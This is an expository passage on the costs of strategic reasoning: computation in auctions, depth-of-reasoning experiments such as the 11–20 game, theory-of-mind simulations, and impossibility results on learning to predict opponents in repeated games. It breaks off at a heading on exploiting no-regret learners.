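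Evidence from real auctions is mostly anecdotal. Pernoud and Gleyze cite an account of how the telephone company GTE prepared for the US government's 1994 spectrum auction. GTE's team estimated rivals' budgets and checked how each licence would fit their existing networks, then concentrated on licences it could reasonably win. It thought it had little chance of winning the Los Angeles licence, because the main Californian company was bidding for it. That licence sold for $26 per inhabitant, while the less profitable Chicago licence sold for $31.

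### What selfish computing costs

Bidders can also waste computation without studying each other. Larson and Sandholm measured this with the miscomputing ratio, which is the total payoff bidders would get if a controller decided what each of them computes, divided by their total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. Bidders choose their own bids in both cases.

Suppose that two bidders can compute for free until a deadline, and that computing would give them valuations of 10 and 9. Both compute, and the first wins and pays 9, so their total payoff is 1. A controller would stop the second from computing, so the first would win for nothing and the total would be 10. The ratio of the two totals is 10. With valuations of 10 and 9.9 it would be 100, and it grows without limit as the valuations get closer. But the seller gains what the bidders lose, so if the seller's revenue is included, the total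 is 10 in both cases and the ratio is 1.

A small charge for computing can give the bidders the best outcome without a controller. If computing costs 0.5, the second bidder expects to lose and doesn't compute, so the first wins at a price of zero. For this to be the only equilibrium, the charge must be smaller than the difference between the bidders' valuations, a condition the published proof omits. With a charge of 2, there is also an equilibrium in which only the second bidder computes, because the first would lose 1 by computing too. The total payoff is then 7 instead of 8. This example assumes that the bidders' algorithms are predictable. If they were unpredictable, a charge could give the bidders a reason to study each other.

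### An impossibility result

Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* proposes four properties for an auction that would spare bidders from studying their rivals, and proves that no auction in which bidders report only information about their valuations has all four in every situation. The auction should be non-deliberative, meaning that the auctioneer doesn't solve the bidders' valuation problems for them. It should be deliberation-proof, so that no bidder gains by working on a rival's problem. It should be non-deceiving, so that no bidder gains by sending a message that would convince others that its true valuation is impossible. And it should be sensitive, meaning that what bidders do affects the outcome.

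A mechanism can easily have three of these properties. An auctioneer with enough computing power could collect every bidder's algorithms and data, do all the computing and charge for it, but such an auction lacks the non-deliberative property. A lottery that ignores the bids gives nobody a reason to study rivals or to lie, but it isn't sensitive.

The auction between A and B shows why the four conflict. With sealed bids, B studies A's problem. To prevent this, B must find out whether A's valuation is high before doing any work, and that information can come only from A. If A's signal is the same for both of its valuations, B learns nothing and studies A anyway. If the signals differ, B gives up when it receives the one for 80. But then A also wants to send that signal when its valuation is 20, because B would drop out and A would win for nothing, gaining 20. If A is honest instead, B works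 out its own valuation, outbids A a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves A to win at a price of 5, so A gains only 11.25 on average. The auction therefore either leaves B to spend effort on modelling A or gives A a reason to manage how B models it.

The theorem shows that every auction of this kind fails in some situations, but not how common those situations are. If studying A cost B more than 2, B wouldn't do it even with sealed bids. *Informationally Simple Incentives* (Gleyze and Pernoud, 2023) shows more broadly that, apart from special cases, a mechanism avoids creating an incentive to learn other people's preferences only if it meets a condition that rules out most economically meaningful mechanisms.

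Some auctions avoid the 2004 theorem's result. *Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions*, by Thompson and Leyton-Brown, states that the theorem covers only auctions that don't depend on knowing bidders' deliberation costs and limits. It also reports that in 2006 Larson described an auction, based on the theory of optimal search, in which bidders never study each other or mislead the seller.

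The theorem also assumes that bidders can investigate one another. Even when they can't, they still have reason to predict whether a rival will investigate its own valuation. In an example from Thompson and Leyton-Brown, two bidders each have a valuation of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each can investigate only its own. Investigating costs 0.1, which is worth paying if the rival doesn't investigate but not if the rival does. If both bidders use the same strategy in equilibrium, each investigates with probability 0.6.

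### How much the agents have to know

Most of these models assume that everyone's performance profiles and costs are common knowledge, meaning that all agents know them, know that the others know them, and so on. In *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm state this assumption explicitly and add that agents can't see what the others are computing. Common knowledge is most plausible for firms that have solved similar problems for years with published algorithms.

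In the bargaining example, the proposer put all its time into a joint plan worth 16 because it knew that the opponent's fallback would be 6. If the fallback had been 7 and the proposer had still offered 6, the opponent would have refused, and the proposer would have been left with its own problem, on which it had done no work. An offer of 7 would have left the proposer with 9. A proposer that is unsure of the fallback therefore has reason to offer more, or to save some time for a plan of its own.

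The trees also need a lot of data. If a solution can take ten different values at each step, there are up to 100,000 possible paths through five steps. The experiments used 1,000 runs for each tree and only two steps.

Finding the best strategy is another large computation. When the algorithms are unpredictable, the proposer may have reason to compute on the opponent's problem, and Larson and Sandholm give an upper limit on the running time that grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. If every node has two branches, the limit is about 4 × 10^22 for five steps. This limit is far too high, since the proposer can be in only 672 positions across the three trees when the deadline arrives. But the number of positions also grows exponentially, and reaches about 242 million with 20 steps. When the algorithms are predictable, the proposer has no reason to compute on the opponent's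 problem, and the running time grows only with the square of the number of steps, even if the deadline is uncertain.

Larson and Sandholm assume that the agents find their strategies in advance, so they don't count this work against the agents' time. A company that had to find its strategy over the same weekend would have less time left for planning routes.

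## How many levels deep to model another mind

For a bidder, a rival's reasoning is harder to predict than the rival's valuation. The valuation doesn't depend on who is studying it, but the reasoning may include a prediction of the bidder's own reasoning, which may include a prediction of the rival's, and so on. An agent with limited time has to stop somewhere, and the number of "I think that you think" steps it carries out is its depth of reasoning.

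Economists often study depth of reasoning with a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. People who don't think about the other players might name any number, so their guesses average 50. A player who expects this should guess 33, a player who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and further steps give 15 and 10. In equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. Rosemarie Nagel and others have run this game since the 1990s and found that guesses bunch around particular numbers, as if people take only a few steps.

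In the level-k model, a level-0 player follows some default, such as guessing at random, and a player at any higher level k plays the best response to level k − 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, each player above level 0 responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In a game where players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and try to guess two-thirds of the average, a level-2 player in the level-k model guesses 22. A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model who thinks the others are half level 0 and half level 1 expects an average of about 42 and guesses 28.

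Both models take a player's level as given. But a player who guesses 22 may have been unable to think further, or may have expected the others to guess 33. Even someone who understands the game completely shouldn't guess 0 if the average is likely to be 30, because 20 would win. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2020) also cites experiments in which people's levels were largely stable within one class of games but not from one class to another.

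### Stopping when the next step costs too much

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) model a player who keeps reasoning until the next step would take more effort than it is worth. The effort depends on the player's ability and the difficulty of the game, and the step's value depends on the game's payoffs.

Suppose the first four steps of reasoning take 1, 2, 5 and 8 units of effort, and each later step takes 1 because the player has spotted the pattern by then. The player stops after two steps if each step is worth 4 units of effort, and after three if each is worth 6. If each is worth 8, the player takes the fourth step, finds the rest easy and solves the game. Like Hay and colleagues' one-step-ahead agent, this player can stop too early, since at a value of 6 it never discovers that the fifth step is easy. Alaoui and Penta intend this, because people can't weigh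 up what they haven't yet thought of.

Alaoui and Penta's value of a reasoning step differs from the value of computation. In one version, it is the most the player could gain by changing its current choice, across everything the opponent might do. This counts gains however unlikely they are, and it is the same for every opponent. A player might therefore reason four steps ahead against someone it expects to take only one, although the extra steps won't change its choice. Alaoui and Penta note that the player could instead stop once it has passed the opponent's depth, which would require only a different interpretation of the model.

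*Strategic Thinking and Value of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2013) describes a player's depth of reasoning as an outcome of the reasoning process, "not a conscious choice". Depth is a choice only in the sense that it changes with the payoffs as if the player had weighed them.

How deeply players think doesn't determine what they do. Alaoui and Penta illustrate this with a variant of a game by Arad and Rubinstein. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names one less than the opponent gets a bonus, and both get 10 extra tokens if they name the same number. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18, and so on down to 11, where the best response to an opponent who names 11 is also to name 11. The original game had no reward for ties, so the best response to 11 was 20, and a choice of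 19 could have come from one step or eleven.

In the model, a player acts one level above the depth it attributes to the opponent, up to its own depth. A player with a depth of four names 18 if it thinks the opponent will take one step and name 19. If it thinks the opponent will take six steps, it can't follow that reasoning, so it names 16, the number it reaches after four steps.

The player's best choice also depends on what the opponent believes about the player. Suppose a player with a depth of five faces an opponent with a depth of three, and the bonus is 20 tokens. If the opponent rates the player highly, the opponent names 17, and the player should name 16 and earn 36 tokens. If the opponent thinks the player will take only one step, the opponent names 18, and the player should name 17 and earn 37. The player therefore earns one more token when the opponent underrates it.

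### Raising the stakes and changing the opponent

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. They told half the students whether each opponent studied humanities or maths and sciences. The other half took a test of logic and game-solving, then learned whether they and their opponents had scored high or low. The bonus was 20 or 80 tokens, worth €1 or €4. Students saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from earlier rounds.

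Each student played against their own group and against the other group. They also played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing within that group, so they knew the opponent hadn't adjusted to them. The table gives the average number chosen. The high-label group combines the maths and science students with the high scorers, and the low-label group combines the humanities students with the low scorers.

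| Group and opponent | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| High-label, against own group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| High-label, against low-label | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| High-label, against low-label playing each other | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Low-label, against own group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Low-label, against high-label | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Low-label, against high-label playing each other | 16.9 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus lowered the average in all six cases, by 0.5 to 1.4, and each difference was statistically significant. Each number lower is one level deeper, so students acted about half a level to one and a half levels deeper.

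The opponent's label made less difference. With the small bonus, high-label students chose higher numbers against the low-label group, as the model predicts, but the evidence was clear only when the low-label students had been playing each other. Low-label students chose about the same numbers whoever they played. With the large bonus, neither group responded clearly to the opponent's label. Alaoui and Penta suggest that once enough money was at stake, high-label students expected the others to reason almost as deeply as they did, but the experiment didn't test this separately. Their later summary reports that the opponent's label affected both groups at both stakes, a stronger claim than the original analysis supports.

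Low-label students chose lower numbers than high-label students, so by the usual measure they reasoned more deeply, but this didn't make them better players. Given what students actually chose, the most profitable number was 17 or 18, and the equilibrium choice of 11 earned the least in nearly every case. With the large bonus, the average low-label student reasoned more deeply than was profitable.

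A larger bonus could also lower people's choices without any extra reasoning. Naming 17 instead of 20 gives up 3 tokens for a chance at the bonus. Ignoring ties, this is worthwhile if the chance is above 15% with a bonus of 20, or above 3.75% with a bonus of 80. Students who were unsure what their opponents would do might therefore have chosen lower numbers when the bonus was larger, even if they reasoned the same way.

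### Limited understanding or low expectations

In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2017) avoided this problem with a test that left the payoffs unchanged. They gave 80 of the students a tutorial on how unlimited reasoning leads to 11, then had them play against people who hadn't received it. A student who had named 18 only because they expected their opponent to name 19 should name 18 again, but one who hadn't been able to think any further might now choose a lower number.

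After the tutorial, low-label students lowered their numbers by 1.92 on average against high-label opponents and by 0.85 against their own group. High-label students lowered theirs by 0.71 against their own group, but their numbers didn't change significantly against low-label opponents. This fits the model, in which a player's depth of reasoning is limited by their own understanding against opponents who seem at least as deep, and by their expectations of the opponent against those who seem shallower. The tutorial may have made 11 look like the answer the experimenters wanted, but that should have lowered choices against every opponent.

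The tutorial also made students respond more to their opponent's label. High-label students chose numbers 1.06 higher against the low-label group than against their own, and low-label students chose numbers 1.14 lower against the high-label group than against their own. Apparently, some students already had beliefs about their opponents but couldn't act on them until they understood the game better.

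When both players' bonuses rise, a student may think harder, expect the opponent to think harder, or both. To separate these effects, Alaoui and Penta had 40 students play for the large bonus against a number that someone had chosen in a small-bonus game. Any change from the small-bonus game must come from the student's own incentives. Any further change when both bonuses are large must come from what the student expects of the opponent. They conclude that a significant fraction of students took their opponents' incentives into account.

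These choices don't directly show how much thinking went into them. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier therefore timed people in the guessing game and in several versions of the 11–20 game. In both, choices that correspond to deeper levels took longer, as expected if each step takes time. In the 11–20 games, higher rewards led people to choose deeper levels but also to decide faster. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier suggest that higher rewards make each step faster, since people generally decide faster when their options differ more in value. The shorter times could also occur if a larger bonus led people to choose lower numbers without taking extra steps, but a regression gave more direct evidence of faster steps.

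Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on four well-known reasoning errors, using tasks without an opponent. Very high stakes increased response times by 40% but improved performance only slightly or not at all. Experience may help even when extra effort doesn't. Acikgoz, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game*, found that financial professionals chose lower numbers than students did, although the two groups scored similarly on a cognitive reflection test.

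### What each further level gains

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) measures the benefit of depth by having simulated agents play each other repeatedly. A zero-order agent looks only for patterns in its opponent's behaviour. A first-order agent also works out what it would do in its opponent's position. A second-order agent allows for an opponent that reasons this way about it, and so on.

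Suppose an agent has played paper several times in rock-paper-scissors. A zero-order opponent expects paper again and plays scissors. A first-order agent foresees this and plays rock. A second-order opponent foresees the rock and plays paper, which a third-order agent beats with scissors. But if the opponent is zero-order, the third-order agent's scissors only draws, while rock would have won. An agent capable of higher-order reasoning therefore also has to judge the level at which its opponent reasons.

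With only three moves, this chain soon repeats, which might limit the benefit of depth. The simulations therefore included a version with five moves, each of which beats one other and loses to one other. In another five-move version, each move beats two others, so predicting what the opponent expects no longer determines a single reply. The fourth game was Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round. The higher token wins the round, and no token can be used twice. In all four games, first- and second-order agents clearly outperformed opponents who reasoned less deeply, while the third order added so little that a small penalty for computation could cancel the gain.

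These games are zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), and a player who randomises correctly can guarantee an average score of zero. Modelling an opponent can raise that average only if the opponent's play has some regularity to exploit.

Economists have also studied whether deep reasoners would drive out simple ones over many generations. Dale Stahl argued in *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1993) that simple players can survive, because one who happens to choose the right action earns as much as one who reasons their way to it. If the effort of reasoning lowers payoffs, the simple player earns more. Erik Mohlin applied the level-k model to the same problem in *Evolution of Theories of Mind* (2012) and found that lower-level players can survive alongside higher-level ones under plausible conditions.

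For example, suppose shopkeepers meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to open in a street with enough trade for one shop. A lone shop earns 2, two shops lose 1 each, and staying away earns 0. Level-0 players always open. Level-1 players expect the rival to open, so they stay away, and reasoning lowers their earnings by 0.1. Level-2 players expect the rival to stay away, so they open, and reasoning lowers their earnings by 0.2. Level-2 players act like level-0 players but earn 0.2 less, so they die out. When 70% of the remaining players are level 0 and 30% are level 1, both types average −0.1. If either becomes more common than this, it earns less than the other, so both survive.

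Sophistication has a clearer advantage when situations keep changing. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2016), Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson compared players who learn what to do in each game separately with players who learn what others want. As new games appear, the players who learn what others want do better because they can apply that knowledge to games they have never played.

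*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) found a similar pattern in simulations of Colored Trails, a negotiation game in which players trade coloured chips to cross a board. Two players make competing offers to a third, who accepts one or neither. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, agents gained little from modelling each other because they could learn from experience which offers worked. When these changed from game to game, agents that didn't model others predicted poorly and scored lower than agents that did.

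### Misjudging an opponent's depth

An agent that adjusts to its opponent's depth may misjudge it. In *When it Pays to Think about the Competition, and When it Doesn't*, Cutler and Staelin simulated two players who take turns choosing between two moves. Each player's skill is the number of moves it can see ahead. Cutler and Staelin generated 2,000 games for each combination of game length and payoff pattern, and compared what the more skilled player earned when it judged the opponent's skill correctly, one level too high or one level too low.

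Players who correctly judged how far ahead their opponent saw earned the most before effort was counted, and those who underestimated it earned the least. Overestimating required the most computation. Suppose a player sees four moves ahead and the opponent sees two. If the player knows this, it can work out the opponent's reply from the next few positions and ignore the positions that follow other replies. It then examines 22 positions under Cutler and Staelin's rules, compared with 30 if it thinks the opponent sees three moves ahead and 18 if it thinks the opponent sees only one.

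Overestimating the opponent therefore earns less and takes more effort than judging it correctly. Underestimating also earns less but saves effort, so it can be the best of the three policies if computation takes enough effort. This is more likely when the opponent is highly skilled or the first move largely determines the outcome, because underestimating then reduces earnings less. Overestimating can still beat underestimating when computation takes little effort.

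The less skilled player's estimation errors made no difference because it can't look far enough ahead to use a better estimate, much as a player in Alaoui and Penta's model can't act on reasoning beyond its own depth. The results cover only errors of one level, in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The players don't consider effort when they choose their moves, so the simulation doesn't show what a player who weighed the effort of each step would do.

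### Rules for when to stop

Many planning models, such as the interactive POMDP, set a maximum depth in advance. Two papers from 2026 propose rules for where to stop.

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) describes how an agent might infer what someone believes from what that person has seen and heard. The agent builds possible explanations of the person's behaviour and scores how well each fits. It stops adding levels of "she thinks that he thinks" when it expects the next level to raise its confidence by less than a fixed amount that represents the mental effort involved.

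Besides this rule, Gurney and Marsella assume several limits. The agent has a maximum depth of its own and an estimate of the other person's, and it never goes beyond the lower of the two. The number of possibilities it can consider also shrinks with depth. For example, if its maximum depth is four and the number of possibilities halves with each level, it can consider one at the second level and none at the third, so it stops at the third level however much it would gain by continuing.

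The confidence score also doesn't measure how good a decision is. In Gurney and Marsella's formula, two rival explanations that each score 0.5 give a confidence of 0.75. They point out that high confidence means only that the behaviour makes sense, not that the agent has picked the right explanation. An agent could therefore add a level that raises its confidence without changing its action, and gain nothing from the effort. With a fixed threshold, it would also stop at the same point whether €1 or €4 was at stake.

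Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Model Agents*, argue for exactly two levels in mobile networks that AI agents manage together, where each agent must decide how far to trust the others' messages. They argue that one level isn't enough because the agent must compare each message with what the sender should have concluded from the data it saw. They consider three too many because each extra level loses information and the agent has no measurements to check the third against.

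One experiment tested this on a simulated signalling storm, in which so many devices try to reconnect that data traffic collapses and the network looks idle. Four of the five small language models, including the one that had to act, had no storms in their training data and misread this one. The acting model chose correctly 5% of the time with one level of modelling, 100% with two and 8.3% with three. The time per message rose from 0.40 milliseconds with one level to 1.52 with two and 2.57 with three.

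The argument assumes that agents know what data the others receive and can check it against their own measurements, which a bidder or negotiator often can't do. It also depends on how one counts levels. Chergui and colleagues define the second level as what a peer believes about the agent's own state, then describe the third in nearly the same words. The comparison that makes trust possible is simpler and uses what the sender should have concluded from its data.

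The loss of information doesn't explain the collapse at three levels either. The cited theorem shows that information can't increase from one level to the next, but not that it runs out after the second. An agent that ignored its third-level estimate would make the same decisions as it did with two levels and would be right every time. The fall to 8.3% must therefore come from how the system used that estimate.

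## Limits on predicting others, and acting without a prediction

Rules for when to stop modelling assume that more modelling would improve the prediction. This assumption can be false when two agents are learning about each other, even if thinking takes no effort.

Every method of prediction can be defeated by some opponent. Suppose a method uses everything that has happened so far to estimate the chance that the opponent will go left rather than right next. An opponent could go left whenever the estimate is 50% or less, and right whenever it is higher. The estimate would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round. A player therefore has to limit the strategies it expects and hope that the opponent's is one of them.

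In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied two players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with a belief about the other's strategy, updates it by the rules of probability, and plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if each belief gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses, the players learn to predict each other and their play comes close to an equilibrium. They call this condition a grain of truth.

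### Why open-minded players can fail

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asked whether players could meet this condition just by keeping an open mind. In many games they can't, because each player chooses a strategy "that his opponent was certain would not be played".

Nachbar illustrates the problem with Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round. If the opponent did use one of these strategies, the player would learn to predict it. But none of the three is a best response to this belief. One best response is to see which side the opponent shows first, then play as if the opponent will keep showing that side.

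If both players do this, whoever wins the first round loses every later round. Suppose both show heads in the first round, so the matcher wins. The matcher stays with heads, the other player switches to tails, and the matcher loses from then on. The matcher has seen heads followed by a run of tails, which only the fair coin could produce, so the matcher sees nothing to gain by changing.

Adding the missing strategy to both players' beliefs doesn't help, because the best response to the larger set is even more complicated. Nachbar proved this for any set of expected strategies that meets a few conditions. The set must not depend on the payoffs, and the same criteria must apply to both players. It must contain trivial variants of each of its strategies, such as one that shows tails wherever the original shows heads. For every strategy that randomises, it must also contain a deterministic one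 that picks among the same moves. When these conditions hold and neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives, then for at least one player, no belief allows both learning to predict every strategy in the set and finding a best response inside it. This result holds in all such games if the players are sufficiently impatient, and in Matching Pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the Battle of the Sexes however patient the players are.

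The proof for Matching Pennies starts with any deterministic strategy in the set. The opponent can win every round by using a trivial variant of that strategy, and because the variant is trivial, it is in the set too. A player who can learn to predict the variant would eventually foresee losing every round and change strategy, so the original strategy is not a best response. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it might produce is also one.

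The set can even contain every strategy that a deterministic computer program can carry out. A player that gives each of them a positive probability has no computable best response. It also can't compute its own belief, because no program can list exactly the programs that carry out a strategy. A player that is itself a program must therefore leave some of its opponent's possible programs out of its belief. Nachbar notes the irony that players with limited abilities might learn to predict each other when unlimited players could not, but only if they happen to leave out the right strategies, which depend on the game.

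Nachbar claims only that open-mindedness can't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction usually fails. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a larger class of games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to predict only opponents who are themselves playing well, so the result requires too much of them. In the Battle of the Sexes, someone who always goes to the concert their partner didn't choose spoils the evening for both, so a player can reasonably rule out such a partner. Norman shows that ruling out such opponents removes the problem in many coordination games. The problem remains in Matching Pennies, because the strategy that always foils the opponent also wins.

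### When payoffs are private

Nachbar's players know the rules and payoffs of the game. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001), each player knows only its own payoffs. Foster and Young don't restrict what the players believe or how they learn from each other's moves.

In their example, two people play Matching Pennies for treats. The loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which coins they showed. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose A is certain to show tails. If B predicts well, B is certain to show heads. But then A, predicting well, would show heads instead. No pair of certain moves is stable, so if both players predict well, at least one of them must randomise.

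A perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves are exactly equally good. Suppose the history so far leads B to think that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake),

where u is the value B places on each outcome. B's prediction depends on the moves so far, and there are only finitely many possible histories at any point. B's tastes, however, could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero, so in every round at least one player is predicting badly.

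This argument assumes players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem also covers patient players, in two-player zero-sum games where both players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium. If the payoffs are changed slightly at random, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles near an equilibrium. Their test of prediction is lenient because it allows occasional bad forecasts as long as the average squared error goes to zero.

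The theorem depends on strict optimisation. The argument no longer applies if a player is willing to randomise between two almost equally good moves, which would lose them very little. An outside observer may also see a pattern that the players can't predict. If both use fictitious play in ordinary Matching Pennies, each coin comes up heads about half the time in the long run. Each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, although both usually choose their next move without randomising.

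### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

Small sets of strategies with a grain of truth are easy to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, and then to defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. That strategy is already in the set, so the players learn to predict each other. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that adding tit for tat to the set destroys this property.

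Leike and colleagues constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that any program can query. The oracle reports whether a given program's probability of producing a given output is above a chosen threshold, even if that program also queries the oracle. Two players can therefore predict each other without simulating each other forever.

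The obvious threat is a program that queries the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, then produces the other. The oracle answers at random with equal chances, so the program produces each output half the time. This is allowed because the oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly one half.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain how this construction avoids the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem applies only if every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart, and some random strategies in the construction's set have none. Foster and Young's theorem applies only if payoffs can vary by any real number, which the construction rules out. The oracle's choices also affect the players' beliefs, so the oracle can make two moves exactly equally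 good.

Wyeth and colleagues also correct the 2016 paper, which had not fully proved that the construction solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They show that in a known repeated game, players who start with a suitable belief over the whole set end up playing close to an equilibrium. If the players don't know the game either, a best response to one's beliefs may not be enough, because a player may never try an action it wrongly thinks is disastrous. Thompson sampling solves this by having the player pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, act on it for a while, and then pick again. For players who do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches one.

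The solution is not computable. A program can approximate the oracle, and its answers will be close to correct if it runs for long enough, but nobody can say how long that takes. All the players must also consult the same oracle. When several sets of mutual predictions would be consistent, the oracle picks one for everybody, so the players begin with much of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

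### Predicting oneself as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with agents that predict their own actions as well as those of others. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, whereas a standard learning agent has beliefs about its surroundings and treats its own strategy as separate. The embedded agent can therefore learn that another agent tends to behave as it does, perhaps because the same people built both, and use its own choices as evidence about the other's.

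In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. If an agent assigns probability q to the other making the same choice as it does, cooperating is worth 3q − 5(1 − q) = 8q − 5 to it, and defecting is worth −3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 8q. It therefore cooperates if q is above 5/8. For an agent facing an exact copy of itself, q is 1, so it cooperates.

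Under a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium, since either player in the example would still gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed fixed. An agent that always cooperates never sees what the other player would have done had the agent defected, so it might never correct a mistaken q. The argument for cooperating also relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, and recommends defecting even against a copy. The agents with the broadest beliefs still need a reflective oracle.

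### How hard an opponent can be to learn

Prediction can also be possible in principle but take too long. In an example from Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, a learner plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a fixed automaton with Q states. Half of the states form a cycle of moves that gives both sides an agreed payoff, as long as the learner makes the right move at each step. The other half form a punishment that works like a combination lock. The learner can escape it only by playing a specific, randomly chosen sequence of cooperation and defection.

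A learner who doesn't know the cycle has an even chance of making a mistake at each new state, so it almost certainly ends up in the lock. With 200 states in total, the lock has 100 moves and 2^100 combinations, about 10^30.

Mor and colleagues then restrict the opponent to the simplest automaton that can sustain a given payoff. They prove that such an automaton groups its states into at most four blocks, one for each combination of the two players' moves, and that there are fewer than 24Q³ automata of this kind with Q states. For 200 states, the limit is 192 million, few enough for a computer to search. This opponent has as many states as the earlier one, so the number of states alone doesn't determine how hard an opponent is to learn. The learner must also know that the opponent is one of these simple automata, since otherwise it can't confine its search to them.

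Mor and colleagues reject the idea of preparing an agent for every possible opponent so that it need not learn from scratch. Such an agent would be an automaton that runs through a tree of tests to identify its opponent, then follows a ready-made best response. They consider this a lookup table that would take far too long to build. A ten-state automaton with two moves can have about 10^23 different sets of instructions, counting separately those that differ only in their state labels.

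In 1993 Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that an automaton trying to outguess a smaller one in a repeated zero-sum game gains nothing in the long run unless its number of states is exponential in the smaller one's. The smaller automaton can pick a random list of n moves beforehand and repeat it. To exploit the list, the larger one has to remember it, which takes about 2^n states because every possible list needs its own state.

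This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a computer with n bits of memory has 2^n states. Remembering a list of 100 heads or tails, for example, takes only 100 bits. Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang, cited by Mor and colleagues, also showed that in zero-sum games a player can find the best strategy against an unknown automaton in polynomial time. The combination lock works because the Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum.

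### Acting without a model

Some decisions don't require a prediction. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other players do, so a player who has one can use it without knowing anything about them. For example, a bidder who knows its own valuation has a dominant strategy in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. An action that is dominant in a single round may not be dominant over many rounds, because other players can respond to it later.

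A player without a dominant strategy can still guarantee itself a minimum average payoff, whatever the others do. The highest minimum it can guarantee is its security value. In the Battle of the Sexes, where meeting at A pays the row player 2 and meeting at B pays it 1, the row player averages 2/3 against either choice by its partner if it chooses A with probability 1/3. No other strategy guarantees more. In the mixed equilibrium, the row player chooses A with probability 2/3 and also averages 2/3, but that average depends on correctly predicting its partner's strategy. Against a partner who always chose B, it would average only 1/3.

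In zero-sum games the security value equals the equilibrium payoff, so a cautious player loses nothing by ignoring an opponent who plays perfectly. In other games a cautious player can lose a lot. A row player who knew its partner would choose A could earn 2.

No-regret learning also needs no model of the opponent, and it can do better than the security value. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A learning rule is no-regret if average regret goes to zero whatever the opponent does. One such rule, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it raises the weights of actions that would have done well in that round. To update the weights, the player needs to know only what each action would have earned.

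If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the rule is tuned to the number of rounds, expected regret over T rounds with n actions is at most √((T ln n)/2). With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 19, or less than 0.02 per round.

Regret, however, is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out how they would have changed if the agent had acted differently. Against tit for tat, defecting scores higher than cooperating in every round, given tit for tat's move in that round. A no-regret learner therefore drifts towards defection and ends up scoring −3 a round, whereas steady cooperation would have scored 3.

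### How an opponent can exploit a no-regret learner

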